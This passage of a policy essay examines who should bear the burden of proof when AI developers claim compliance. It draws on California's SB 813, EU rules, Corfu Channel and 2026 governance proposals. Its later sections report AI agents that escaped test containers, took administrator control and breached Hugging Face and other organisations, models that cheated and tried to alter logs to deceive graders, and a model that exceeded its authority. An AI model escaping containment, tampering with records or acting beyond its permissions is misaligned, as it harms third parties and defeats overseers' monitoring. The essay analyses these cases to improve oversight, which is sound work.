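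He also warns against relying too much on the nuclear comparison. Some nuclear agreements worked partly because both sides accepted that they were roughly equal and could destroy each other. If a lead in AI could become a permanent advantage, the leader might refuse any monitoring that would alert its rival in time to catch up. Daley's agreement is more modest than the ban on biological weapons models that State A wants to enforce. It would let each side know that a large training run was under way, but would not establish that the resulting model lacks any particular capability.

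## Who bears the burden after compliance is shown, and is that fair?

Suppose State A and Developer B's home state sign an agreement despite these difficulties. B does everything the agreement requires: it keeps its records, runs the prescribed tests and gets a favourable audit. Then an informant tells State A that somebody has learned from B's model how to grow a dangerous virus. State A brings a complaint, and B responds with its audit report.

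The drafters could have given that report one of three legal effects. It could *end the case*, so that the tribunal dismisses the complaint without hearing the informant. It could create a *rebuttable presumption*, so that the tribunal decides for B unless State A disproves the presumed fact. Or it could be *one piece of evidence*, which the tribunal weighs against the informant's story. Under this last rule, the report doesn't change which side has to persuade the tribunal, so that side loses if the tribunal can't tell whether the informant is lying.

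Presumptions also vary in strength. Under a strong one, State A must persuade the tribunal that the presumed fact is false. Under a weak one, State A only has to produce some credible evidence against that fact, and the tribunal then decides as if the presumption had never existed.

The drafters must also choose whether to presume that B took reasonable care or that B's model lacks the capability. An audit of B's conduct is much better evidence for the first.

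### How California changed its mind

California's legislators tried all three effects in one bill, SB 813, within about eighteen months. Senator Jerry McNerney originally planned for private bodies, designated by the state's Attorney General, to certify AI models. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) analyses the March 2025 version, which made a certificate an affirmative defence. A defendant could defeat a claim for injury or property damage, except one for intentional misconduct, by showing that the model held a certificate at the time.

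The committee called this near total immunity and said it would protect companies using a model as well as the developer. In its example, a company buys a certified AI system for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems, sends the cars out anyway and kills a pedestrian. The victim's family could not have held either the company or the developer liable. Since only intentional misconduct would defeat the defence, companies would also have had a reason not to look for faults. The committee worried that certifiers competing for customers would lower their standards. The bill's sponsor, an organisation called Fathom, expected only a handful of bodies to qualify as certifiers, including itself.

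McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that protected only developers. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the May 2025 version of the bill, which presumed that the developer of a certified model had exercised reasonable care. A plaintiff could rebut the presumption with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it.

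That wording suggests a weak presumption, which might have changed little because a person suing for negligence normally has to prove a lack of care anyway. The committee still thought the presumption could make trials more complex, at a cost of about $10,500 per day in court.

The Consumer Attorneys of California wanted courts to keep treating compliance as ordinary evidence. In their view, a company could argue that meeting good standards was careful enough, but an injured person should not lose because the certifier's standards were poor. The opposing argument, in the bill's early findings (reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813*, 2026), was that less risk of litigation would encourage investment and heightened care. Certification was voluntary, so without legal protection developers had less reason to seek it.

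The presumption disappeared when McNerney rebuilt the bill around a state commission and "independent verification organizations". In July 2026, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) set out an amendment that gave audits the weakest of the three effects. The legislature had also dropped the commission by the time Governor Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), having an audit done to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that an AI system caused harm.

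The clause does not specify which side the audit helps, so an injured person could presumably use a critical audit against the developer. The law doesn't require any developer to have an audit, and failing to meet one of the law's standards does not by itself create liability. California's law therefore lacks the special protection in court that earlier drafts would have given developers with certified models. A state agency has until January 2028 to write the criteria for designating verification organisations.

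### What European codes and standards do

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them, among other duties. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models that pose systemic risk, including testing the models and reducing the risks. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) explain how providers can show that they have met these duties. The guidelines treat codes of practice differently from *harmonised standards*, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request.

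Following an approved code is an accepted way for a provider to demonstrate compliance, though it creates no legal presumption of compliance. The Commission concentrates on checking whether the provider keeps to the code. A provider that doesn't follow the code must show by other adequate means that it complies, for example by submitting a *gap analysis* that compares its own measures with the code's. It can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models. The Commission may reduce a fine because a provider kept its commitments under the code.

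Compliance with a harmonised standard creates a presumption of conformity. Article 53, as reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, limits the presumption to the obligations the standard covers. If a standard covered documentation but not copyright, a provider that followed it would still have to show that it had met its copyright obligations.

| Rule | What the developer shows | Legal effect |
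|---|---|---|
| SB 813, March 2025 | A certificate for the model | Defeats claims for injury or damage, except for intentional misconduct |
| SB 813, May 2025 | A certificate for the model | Rebuttable presumption of reasonable care |
| SB 813, as enacted | An audit to a recognised standard | Relevant evidence |
| EU code of practice | Adherence to the code | Accepted way of demonstrating compliance, and possibly a lower fine |
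| EU harmonised standard | Compliance with the standard | Presumption of conformity with the duties it covers |

The two presumptions concern the developer's conduct, and none of these rules presumes that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to test a model itself and to require a provider to withdraw it from the market. If Developer B's agreement created a presumption, State A would want a similar power to examine the model, since otherwise it might have no way to rebut the presumption.

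### Should anyone lose for failing to prove the unprovable?

Developers who want proof of compliance to count for more can argue from fairness that nobody should lose for failing to prove something unprovable, that people should be able to know their duties in advance, and that the side that holds the records should produce them. These premises seem to imply that B should have to prove what it did, and that State A should have to prove what B's model can do.

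B benefits from the premise about unprovable facts. It can't test every prompt, so if the tribunal demands proof of absence, B loses whether or not its model is dangerous. European regulators have accepted a related point about old records. Under the guidelines, providers that released models before August 2025 don't have to retrain them or make them unlearn anything if some of the information about the training data is unavailable or would be disproportionately hard to retrieve. They must disclose what is missing and justify its absence.

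Small developers may need this kind of allowance more than B does. Suppose Developer C, a ten-person company, downloads a published model, fine-tunes it for laboratory work and publishes the new weights. C may not know what the original developer trained the model on, so it can't prove even the positive facts that B can. It also can't account for what strangers do with the weights afterwards.

But State A can use the same premise. Without access to B's model, it can't produce the transcript that would prove the model has the capability, so a rule requiring that proof also demands something State A can't supply. The drafters could solve this problem by letting inspectors test the model, but no amount of access would let B rule out every way of using it. The premise therefore supports making State A persuade the tribunal only if State A, or testers it trusts, can examine the model. Anyone can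 download C's model, so it easily meets this condition.

Fairness also depends on what happens to B if it loses. It seems unjust to fine B, or to declare that it broke the law, because it could not disprove an accusation. It seems much less unjust to withhold permission to release the model until somebody resolves the doubt. A drug company may not sell a drug that it can't show is safe enough, and few people regard this as a punishment. An agreement could make the same distinction by requiring State A to prove a breach before B faces a penalty, and requiring B to meet a safety standard before it releases a model.

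### Can developers know their duties in advance?

Developer B can read a test protocol before it trains a model, but it can't know what the model will be able to do until after training. Duties about process are therefore easier to know in advance, though only if they are written clearly. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that the 2025 version of SB 813 left terms such as "heightened care" and "significant harm" without clear criteria. TechNet, a trade association, objected in 2026 that Ohio and Connecticut were pursuing similar but distinct frameworks, so developers might face conflicting lists of best practices. Both organisations represent companies that would have to comply, but their complaints are reasonable and matter most to Developer C, which has no compliance department.

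State A has the opposite worry, that a dishonest developer will prepare for the test. Drawing the tasks after B has committed to its weights prevents much of this, but it doesn't help with dangers that nobody foresaw when writing the protocol. A general duty of care would cover some of those dangers, but it would also make B's obligations harder to predict.

A fair compromise would be to judge B's past conduct by the rules in force at the time, but let new evidence affect whether it may keep using the model. B would have no reason to fear a penalty for missing a test that did not exist yet, and State A would not have to tolerate a dangerous model just because it passed an older test.

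### When one side holds all the evidence

In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the International Court of Justice considered a case much like State A's. In October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, in the strait between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu, and more than forty sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines. It argued that Albania must at least have known about them, but most of the evidence for this was on Albanian territory, where Britain could not investigate.

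The Court refused to infer Albania's knowledge merely from its control of the waters, and said this control did not shift the burden of proof. But it recognised that a state's exclusive control of its territory often prevents another state from getting direct proof, so it allowed Britain to rely more liberally on inferences from circumstantial evidence, as long as they left no room for reasonable doubt.

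The Court relied on evidence that Albania had been keeping a close watch on the strait, and on experts who inspected the coast and concluded that Albania's lookouts should have noticed anybody laying the mines. Although the Court never established who had laid them, it held Albania responsible by eleven votes to five, because Albania must have known of the mines and had not warned the ships.

On this reasoning, State A could build a case from indirect evidence, but it would not win merely because B controls the model and the logs. It would need evidence of something that an innocent company was unlikely to have done, such as deleting its test logs the day after the accusation. It would not be enough to show that B had bought data on dangerous viruses, hired specialists in them and left a lot of chip time unaccounted for. A company developing vaccines might buy the same data and hire the same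 people, and unaccounted chip time can result from bad bookkeeping.

State A might do better to accuse B's home state of ignoring a danger it knew about. If officials had received an alarming test result and told nobody, State A could base its case on what they knew and when, without proving everything the model could do. The drafters would have to include a duty to warn other states, since the Court's reasoning about mines in a shipping lane would not automatically extend to AI models.

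In *Corfu Channel*, Britain refused to produce certain naval orders, citing secrecy, and the Court declined to draw conclusions from the refusal that went beyond what the events themselves showed. A tribunal that followed this example might not count it against B if B withheld its training records as trade secrets. If the drafters want missing records to count against B, they should list the required records, the acceptable excuses for withholding them and the consequences.

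In November 1946, Britain also swept the strait for mines without Albania's consent, partly to get evidence. The Court used what the sweep found but held unanimously that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty. State A would risk a similar ruling if it hacked into B's data centre to get the model, which is another reason to give A a lawful way to have the model tested.

Making whoever holds the records produce them is of limited use with Developer C, because C holds very few. The records of the original training belong to another company, which may be in a country outside the agreement. It would be reasonable to require C to keep records of its own fine-tuning, but a tribunal should not treat gaps in C's knowledge as signs of concealment.

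### The case for making developers show that their models are safe

Many people would reject this division of the burden. TechEquity, an advocacy group quoted by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, holds that developers must bear the burden of proving their tools do not create harm. The committee also quotes the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful models. According to the letter, developers should build such systems only once people are confident that the risks will be manageable, and this confidence should be greater when the possible effects are larger.

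Good arguments support this *affirmative-safety* position. B chose to build the model and earns money from it, while the people who might die in an attack had no say. No court could compensate them afterwards. B is also best placed to reduce the uncertainty. B has a reason to pay for better tests if doubt counts against it, but may prefer to leave the doubt unresolved if doubt counts in its favour.

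The main reply is that a literal demand for proof of safety amounts to a ban. Nobody knows how to prove that a capable model has no dangerous ability, so the rule would stop harmless models along with dangerous ones. It would also let State A block any model from a rival's company by making an accusation. Supporters could answer that they would accept a ban until the science improves. That position is coherent, but states should then openly debate a ban, including the losses to medicine and research, rather than adopt one through a rule about evidence.

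Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed something less demanding. In a June 2026 essay quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, he compares advanced AI models to aeroplanes. He wants testing and auditing to be mandatory and the government to block or reverse the release of any model that does not meet high safety standards. Aviation regulators approve an aircraft against written requirements and do not ask for proof that it can never crash. Under Amodei's proposal, developers would still have to provide evidence before release, but it would be evidence they could produce. The comparison makes AI regulation look more mature than it is, though, because aviation regulators have decades of accident investigations to learn from.

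How far a passed check should shift the burden depends on which mistake is worse. Take the invented population from earlier, with 900 compliant developers and 100 in breach, and suppose that the tribunal cannot tell them apart. If doubt counts against the developers, 900 of them lose wrongly. If it counts in their favour, 100 violators win. Making developers bear the burden is the better rule only if clearing one violator is more than nine times as bad as blocking one compliant developer. The same calculation for developers that have passed a check gives these figures:

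| Share of violators that pass the check (invented) | Compliant developers and violators that pass | How many times worse clearing a violator must be |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 900 and 100 | 9 |
| 90% | 855 and 90 | 9.5 |
| 30% | 855 and 30 | 28.5 |
| 5% | 855 and 5 | 171 |

A check that nearly all violators pass gives the drafters almost no reason to move the burden to State A. A good check gives them a much stronger reason, but not a strong enough one if they think clearing a violator is a thousand times as bad as blocking a compliant developer.

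B could object that someone can have a forbidden model without causing an attack. If only one such model in 10,000 contributed to an attack, the expected harm from clearing a violator would be a ten-thousandth of the harm from an attack. Nobody knows the real figure, and I expect people who disagree about the burden of proof to disagree about this number too.

 

### Who pays for compliance

Audits, record-keeping and legal advice cost money, and much of the cost is not proportional to a company's size. A $2 million audit (an invented figure) would take 0.4% of annual revenue at a company with $500 million in revenue and 20% at one with $10 million. B might welcome expensive rules that keep C out of its market.

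Penalties can have the same effect. The European guidelines put the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum is €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 million, that would be three quarters of a year's sales, though regulators need not impose the maximum.

Legislators often protect small developers by exempting them. Illinois requires audits only from companies with very large revenues. The European Commission's *Article 53* page describes the EU's exemption for open-source models. It frees their providers from some documentation duties but doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. To qualify, the developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, and must not make money from access to it. According to the guidelines, C could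 sell optional support and keep the exemption, but would lose it if it let universities use the model for free but charged businesses.

These exemptions are fair to C but create a problem for State A, because a model's danger does not depend on its developer's revenue. Maiwald and colleagues' protein models took little computation to train, and a company like C could afford to make one. If C has no duty to keep records or run tests, State A will have no process evidence about the kind of small, specialised model that worries it.

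Governments or a pooled fund could pay evaluators instead. Anthropic's proposed framework for regulation, as the Assembly committee describes it, suggests this so that evaluators do not depend on the developers they examine. States could also use such a fund to test small biology models. State A would benefit from the tests, so it would have little reason to object to paying a share.

Disclosure is also a burden, and B would bear more of it than C, which has already published its weights. The European Commission undertakes to protect trade secrets in the material it collects, but B may not trust a rival state to do the same. Under the enacted SB 813, verification organisations may remove sensitive information from their annual reports, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as secrecy permits, and keep the full version for five years. An agreement could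 apply the same rule to B's records and let a neutral examiner read the originals, so that B could protect real secrets but could not withhold other information by calling it secret.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Some of these problems would be easier if the duties applied to a company as a whole. The March 2025 version of California's SB 813 left it unclear whether certifiers would certify developers, models or both, and McNerney then agreed to limit certification to particular models and applications. The enacted law falls between a company-wide and a model-specific approach, since its audits examine the internal controls, processes or systems that a company has set up for a model in order to comply with state law.

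In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, a federal proposal that goes further towards regulating the company. Large developers would have to hire a licensed verification organisation twice a year to check their compliance and assess whether their governance, risk monitoring and safeguards were adequate. The verifier would have access to staff and unredacted records.

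This approach suits Developer B in some ways. B can describe its approval procedures and show that it follows them, and it would not need a new certificate every time it fine-tuned a model. State A would also gain, because the verifier could ask about models that B uses internally and has never released. But even a well-run company can produce a model with a forbidden ability, so State A would still need some way to have the models tested.

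Regulating Developer C as a company could achieve very little. A rule for large developers would not cover it, and a rule for all developers would stop working if C closed down after publishing its weights. The company would then have no records to produce or staff to question, but other people could still use and modify its model.

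## Would breaches still be caught?

State A wants an agreement that stops dangerous models, so it gains little from a rule that Developer B can satisfy while keeping a dangerous model. A rule that is fair to developers could still be bad if it lets too many dangerous models through.

### Four versions of Developer B

B may or may not have followed the required process, and its model may or may not have the forbidden capability. Call B *careful* if it kept its records, ran the prescribed tests and passed its audit, and *careless* if it didn't. Call its model *dangerous* if it has the capability and *safe* if it doesn't. A tribunal could judge B under any of three rules:

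- *Proof of absence:* B loses unless it proves that its model lacks the capability.
- *Process only:* B loses if it skipped part of the process, and the tribunal hears no evidence about what the model can do.
- *Process plus red line:* B must prove that it followed the process, and State A may still prove that the model has the capability. If A succeeds, B must withdraw the model, however careful B was.

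| Version of B | Proof of absence | Process only | Process plus red line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, safe model | Loses | Wins | Wins |
| Careful, dangerous model | Loses | Wins and keeps the model | Keeps the model until somebody proves what it can do |
| Careless, safe model | Loses | Pays a penalty for what it skipped | Pays a penalty for what it skipped |
| Careless, dangerous model | Loses | Pays the penalty but may keep the model | Pays the penalty, and loses the model if somebody proves what it can do |

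Every version of B loses under proof of absence, because none of them can prove that its model lacks the capability. The rule stops both dangerous models, but it also stops both safe ones, and it gives B no reason to be careful, since care doesn't change the result.

If a tribunal were more lenient and accepted clean results on a thorough set of tests as proof that a model lacks the capability, the careful B with a dangerous model would also win, because its model passed those tests. Harder tests would catch more such models, but an agreement could require the same tests under the other two rules.

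Suppose that in the invented population of 1,000 developers from earlier, 30 of the 100 dangerous models and 855 of the 900 safe ones pass the check, and that nobody may use a model that fails. The proof-of-absence rule would block all 900 safe models and miss no dangerous ones, while the process-only rule would block 45 safe models and leave 30 dangerous ones in use. If State A can still enforce the red line, the number of dangerous models in use will fall over time. If each one had an independent one-in-five chance of being exposed each year, about 12 would be left after four years. That is probably optimistic, because an examiner who repeats the same tests each year will tend to miss the same models.

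The penalty for a careful developer with a dangerous model also affects how many such models are found and reported. If B expects a heavy fine, it has a reason to stop looking once it has passed. If B only has to withdraw the model, it loses less by reporting what it finds, though it may still lose a lot of money.

### Four ways a process can fail

Some developers will only appear careful, and others will be careful and still miss something. Different failures need different checks.

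| What goes wrong | Check | What the check may miss |
|---|---|---|
| The records are false | Random sampling of the records, and whistleblowers | A few false entries that hardly anyone knows about |
| B did something outside the records | Challenge inspections, compute accounting and whistleblowers | Small training runs and copied weights |
| B changed the model after approval | A renewed review after every important change | Changes that B doesn't report |
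| B followed a sound process that missed the danger | Incident reports, new tests and a power to withdraw the model | Harm that happens before anyone notices a problem |

Whistleblowers are most useful against large frauds. Suppose each employee who knows about a fraud has an independent 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 64% if 20 people know, but 14% if only three do. Three people could be enough to carry out a short fine-tuning run, which compute accounting would also miss.

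A *challenge inspection* lets one state demand a visit at short notice to a site another state has not declared. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members this right, though three quarters of its executive council can vote to stop an inspection. A similar rule would let State A follow up an informant's tip about a hidden data centre while giving B's home state some protection from harassment. Inspectors could count the chips there and question the staff. They would be much less likely to find a copy of a model's weights, which B could encrypt and keep on an ordinary disk.

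AI models may also tamper with the records. In its technical report on a July 2026 incident, OpenAI says its models sometimes cheated on tasks and then tried to erase or alter their message logs to deceive the automated graders. The attempts OpenAI observed did not change the logs that its graders and monitors saw. OpenAI has since recommended storing these logs in a form that nobody can edit, such as write-once storage, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. If the logs could be edited, an auditor would have to consider whether the model had falsified B's records without B knowing.

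A renewed review should cover changes to the surrounding software as well as to the weights. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to break into computer infrastructure during a security test. It found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's software and standing instructions. If B's auditor had approved a model only in that setting, her approval would be weak evidence about the same model in a research laboratory.

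### What the warnings at OpenAI led to

The July incident shows that a developer with sensible safeguards can still miss a danger. OpenAI was testing whether its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran them as *agents*, which carry out tasks with software tools. Some broke out of the test environment and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A red line against unauthorised attacks on other people's computers would cover this, though a biological weapons ban would not.

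OpenAI believed that it had isolated the tests. Each agent worked in its own container, a closed-off software environment, and was supposed to get software packages through an internal service instead of the public internet. OpenAI also monitored for suspicious activity. It had switched off the safeguards that stop its public models from hacking so that it could measure the models' full ability, but this made the tests more dangerous to run.

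Agents used previously unknown flaws in the internal service to reach the internet. They then looked for solutions to their test questions and inferred that Hugging Face might have them. OpenAI had received several warnings by then:

| Date in 2026 | Warning | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages through the package service, as well as forbidden internet access | Agents went on using the service to exchange messages |
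| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a security test | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
| 5 July | After the service failed, responders found that somebody had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI took it offline, blocked the known routes and resumed security tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
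| 19 July | A monitoring tool raised another alert | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July and began to contain them |

The agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, two weeks after on-call staff let the test continue. OpenAI had fixed the flaw it knew about, but the agents found another the day after testing resumed.

OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI also describes the incident as an outlier caused by a rare combination of events. That description is hard to accept fully, because an agent had already tried to get around the internet restrictions on 8 May, and others had succeeded by 26 May.

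An auditor visiting in June could have confirmed that OpenAI had isolated containers, monitoring tools and staff on call. To find the weakness, she would have had to ask what the staff did after an alert and whether they told anyone senior. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand why the agents' messages were important, although another team had seen such messages in May.

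OpenAI has since changed what its staff must do when they are unsure. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If the alert suggests a serious security violation, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. This is a small reversal of the burden of proof from June, when the responders let the test run because they saw no need to stop it. An outsider can check from timestamps whether staff followed the new rule. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computation that the monitored models use.

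### Why an outsider noticed first

Hugging Face caught the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an autonomous AI agent without knowing whose it was, and OpenAI identified itself as the source five days later. OpenAI had found Hugging Face passwords and other credentials in files its agents had left behind. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Its investigators had also found the name of one of OpenAI's internal servers.

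OpenAI and Hugging Face linked the attack on Hugging Face to OpenAI's agents by comparing evidence. An agreement could make this easier by requiring victims and developers to report incidents to the same body. Developers should also have to report attempted escapes, since OpenAI's agents had been trying to escape for two months before the attack.

The reporting duty shouldn't depend on proof of malicious intent. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account of the attack told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI also thinks the agents were trying to solve the test questions. Hugging Face still suffered a breach, though the agents' goals matter for preventing another attack.

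Anthropic disclosed a similar failure on 30 July. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) reports that Anthropic's models breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. Even if everyone involved was honest, a record of the intended configuration would not have matched the actual one. So inspectors can't rely on a document to establish that a test environment is sealed, and somebody has to test it by trying to get out. OpenAI now runs such tests continuously, using teams of its strongest models.

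State A should be cautious about relying on incident reports to enforce a ban on biological weapons models. A break-in leaves traces on the victim's computers, and Hugging Face noticed within days. But if somebody used B's model to learn how to grow a virus, there might be no victim to report it until an outbreak. Reports of near misses, such as a customer getting part of the forbidden help before B closed the account, would give earlier warning. B can't report a near miss, though, if somebody is running a stolen copy of its model on private computers.

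### When tests held back a model

A few months after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI held back a model before release because of its test results. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) says that the company dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirms that the company held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

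This process worked better because the tests examined what the model did, rather than whether staff had completed the paperwork, and because OpenAI treated an unsatisfactory result as a reason not to proceed. The company now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release.

However, OpenAI wrote the standards, ran the tests and made the decision, so outsiders have little way to tell whether it set the standards high enough. One shelved model shows that a model can fail OpenAI's tests, but not how many dangerous models would pass them. The reported problem was also the model's disposition to exceed its authority. Testers may notice that disposition during ordinary tasks, whereas a forbidden capability may never show up in them.

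Limited use by employees can uncover problems that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some staff access to a model trained for long tasks. This use revealed new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures and improved its monitoring, then restored limited access.

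If B was careful but its model was still dangerous, it might be caught in the same way, before the model reached the public. B's staff would have to include biologists who checked whether the model gave dangerous help, since ordinary office use might never reveal it. B would also have to keep control of the weights. If Developer C publishes a model's weights and discovers the problem a week later, it can't pause everyone else's copies.

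### Who tests the model, and who can stop it

Three proposals from 2026 would combine duties about process with evidence about the model itself. They differ most in who could overrule the developer.

| | Amodei | ARI | OpenAI's safety cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models above a computing threshold | Developers that have begun or completed a training run of at least 10^26 operations and spent $100 million on training in a year | Reinforcement learning for the most advanced models |
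| Who examines the model | A government agency or an authorised private body | The government, possibly joined later by accredited private bodies | The company's own staff, with access for auditors |
| Who can stop it | The government can block or reverse a release | The government can halt development, internal use or release, subject to the courts | Any of the senior staff who review the case |
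| Status | Proposed law | Proposed law | Company guidelines |

Amodei's June 2026 essay comparing AI models to aeroplanes, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposes that a qualified third party carry out the mandatory tests. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three risks. The government could block a release only because of one of these four risks, subject to safeguards against political favouritism. Developers would also have to report safety incidents promptly.

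The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 813 describes Anthropic's accompanying framework, which would give evaluators an unredacted risk report and access to the developer's most capable models. The evaluators would publish a review stating whether they disagreed with the developer's main claims, and the developer generally could not stop them from criticising the company. OpenAI had more control over METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol than a developer would have under this framework.

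Under Amodei's plan, a careful developer with a dangerous model could pass its own tests and still lose permission to release it. But the power he describes applies to releases, and the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The proposed duty to report incidents would have applied only after something had gone wrong.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a policy group, would cover internal use as well. Under the proposal in ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the government would examine from the outset whether each developer follows its published safety framework and whether that framework meets the federal minimum. An Illinois auditor has to answer only something like the first question. The second matters when a careful developer has a dangerous model, because the developer may have followed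 a framework that was too weak to prevent the danger.

ARI would have government teams test models and inspect safety practices, since each can expose failures that the other misses. A test may show that a model has crossed a danger threshold and its developer did nothing, and an inspection may show that the developer never ran the test. Incident reports or protected whistleblowers could trigger examinations between the scheduled ones. Passing an examination would give the developer no immunity and no presumption in its favour in a lawsuit.

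The plan assigns the burden of proof according to what is at stake. While the adequacy of a safeguard is in dispute, the developer must stop further development or deployment. To use its emergency powers, the government needs substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. An emergency order would take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. A single informant's story about Developer B might justify an examination without being enough to keep an emergency order in force.

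OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes guidelines for OpenAI and other developers. They apply to *reinforcement learning*, in which a model earns a score for its attempts at tasks and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Developers would have to complete structured safety documentation before continuing this training on their most advanced models. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as arguments about deployment, but OpenAI would require them earlier, while the model is still changing. OpenAI admits that it can't yet make such arguments as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, and it calls full safety cases an aspiration.

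A summary on a Chinese financial news site, by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how the review would work:

1. The training team argues that its alignment training, containment and monitoring are good enough.
2. Another employee writes a *dissent report* that looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk, and the team has to respond.
3. Senior staff, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run.
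4. Training pauses automatically if nobody answers a priority alert in time.
5. If a new fact could invalidate the case, such as a newly discovered security flaw, the company starts a plan for pausing every affected run.

The dissent report is a good safeguard against a sound process missing a danger, because somebody has the job of finding what the process overlooked. The automatic pause would also have been useful in the spring and summer of 2026, though the June alert did get a response, which was wrong. The main weakness is that everyone with a veto works for the company, which loses money when it stops training. The guidelines also don't cover deployment.

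OpenAI has been reluctant to give governments the final decision. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reports that the company called for international technical standards in September but did not intend them as a system of licences, mandatory pre-release testing or model approval. Governments would decide whether to put the standards into law.

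By the end of November, OpenAI's leaders had proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. The first threshold would focus on whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

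Whether breaches would be caught is easier to prove than the absence of a capability. Testers could plant 300 known examples of misbehaviour among a model's records and count how many the monitors catch. They would know the right answers, though the result would still depend on whether the planted examples resemble real misbehaviour. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that OpenAI's proposal for limits on superintelligence leaves open how anyone would enforce them. OpenAI suggests basing the limits partly on how well a model predicts text, but its published scores come from its own internal code, and outsiders can't verify them.

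None of these proposals is designed for the small biology models that worry State A. ARI's computing threshold is about 17,500 times the computation used for Maiwald and colleagues' largest protein model. ARI wants the regulator to eventually define covered models by their capabilities. Until then, State A could act against a small, dangerous biology model only if the agreement still banned the capability itself.
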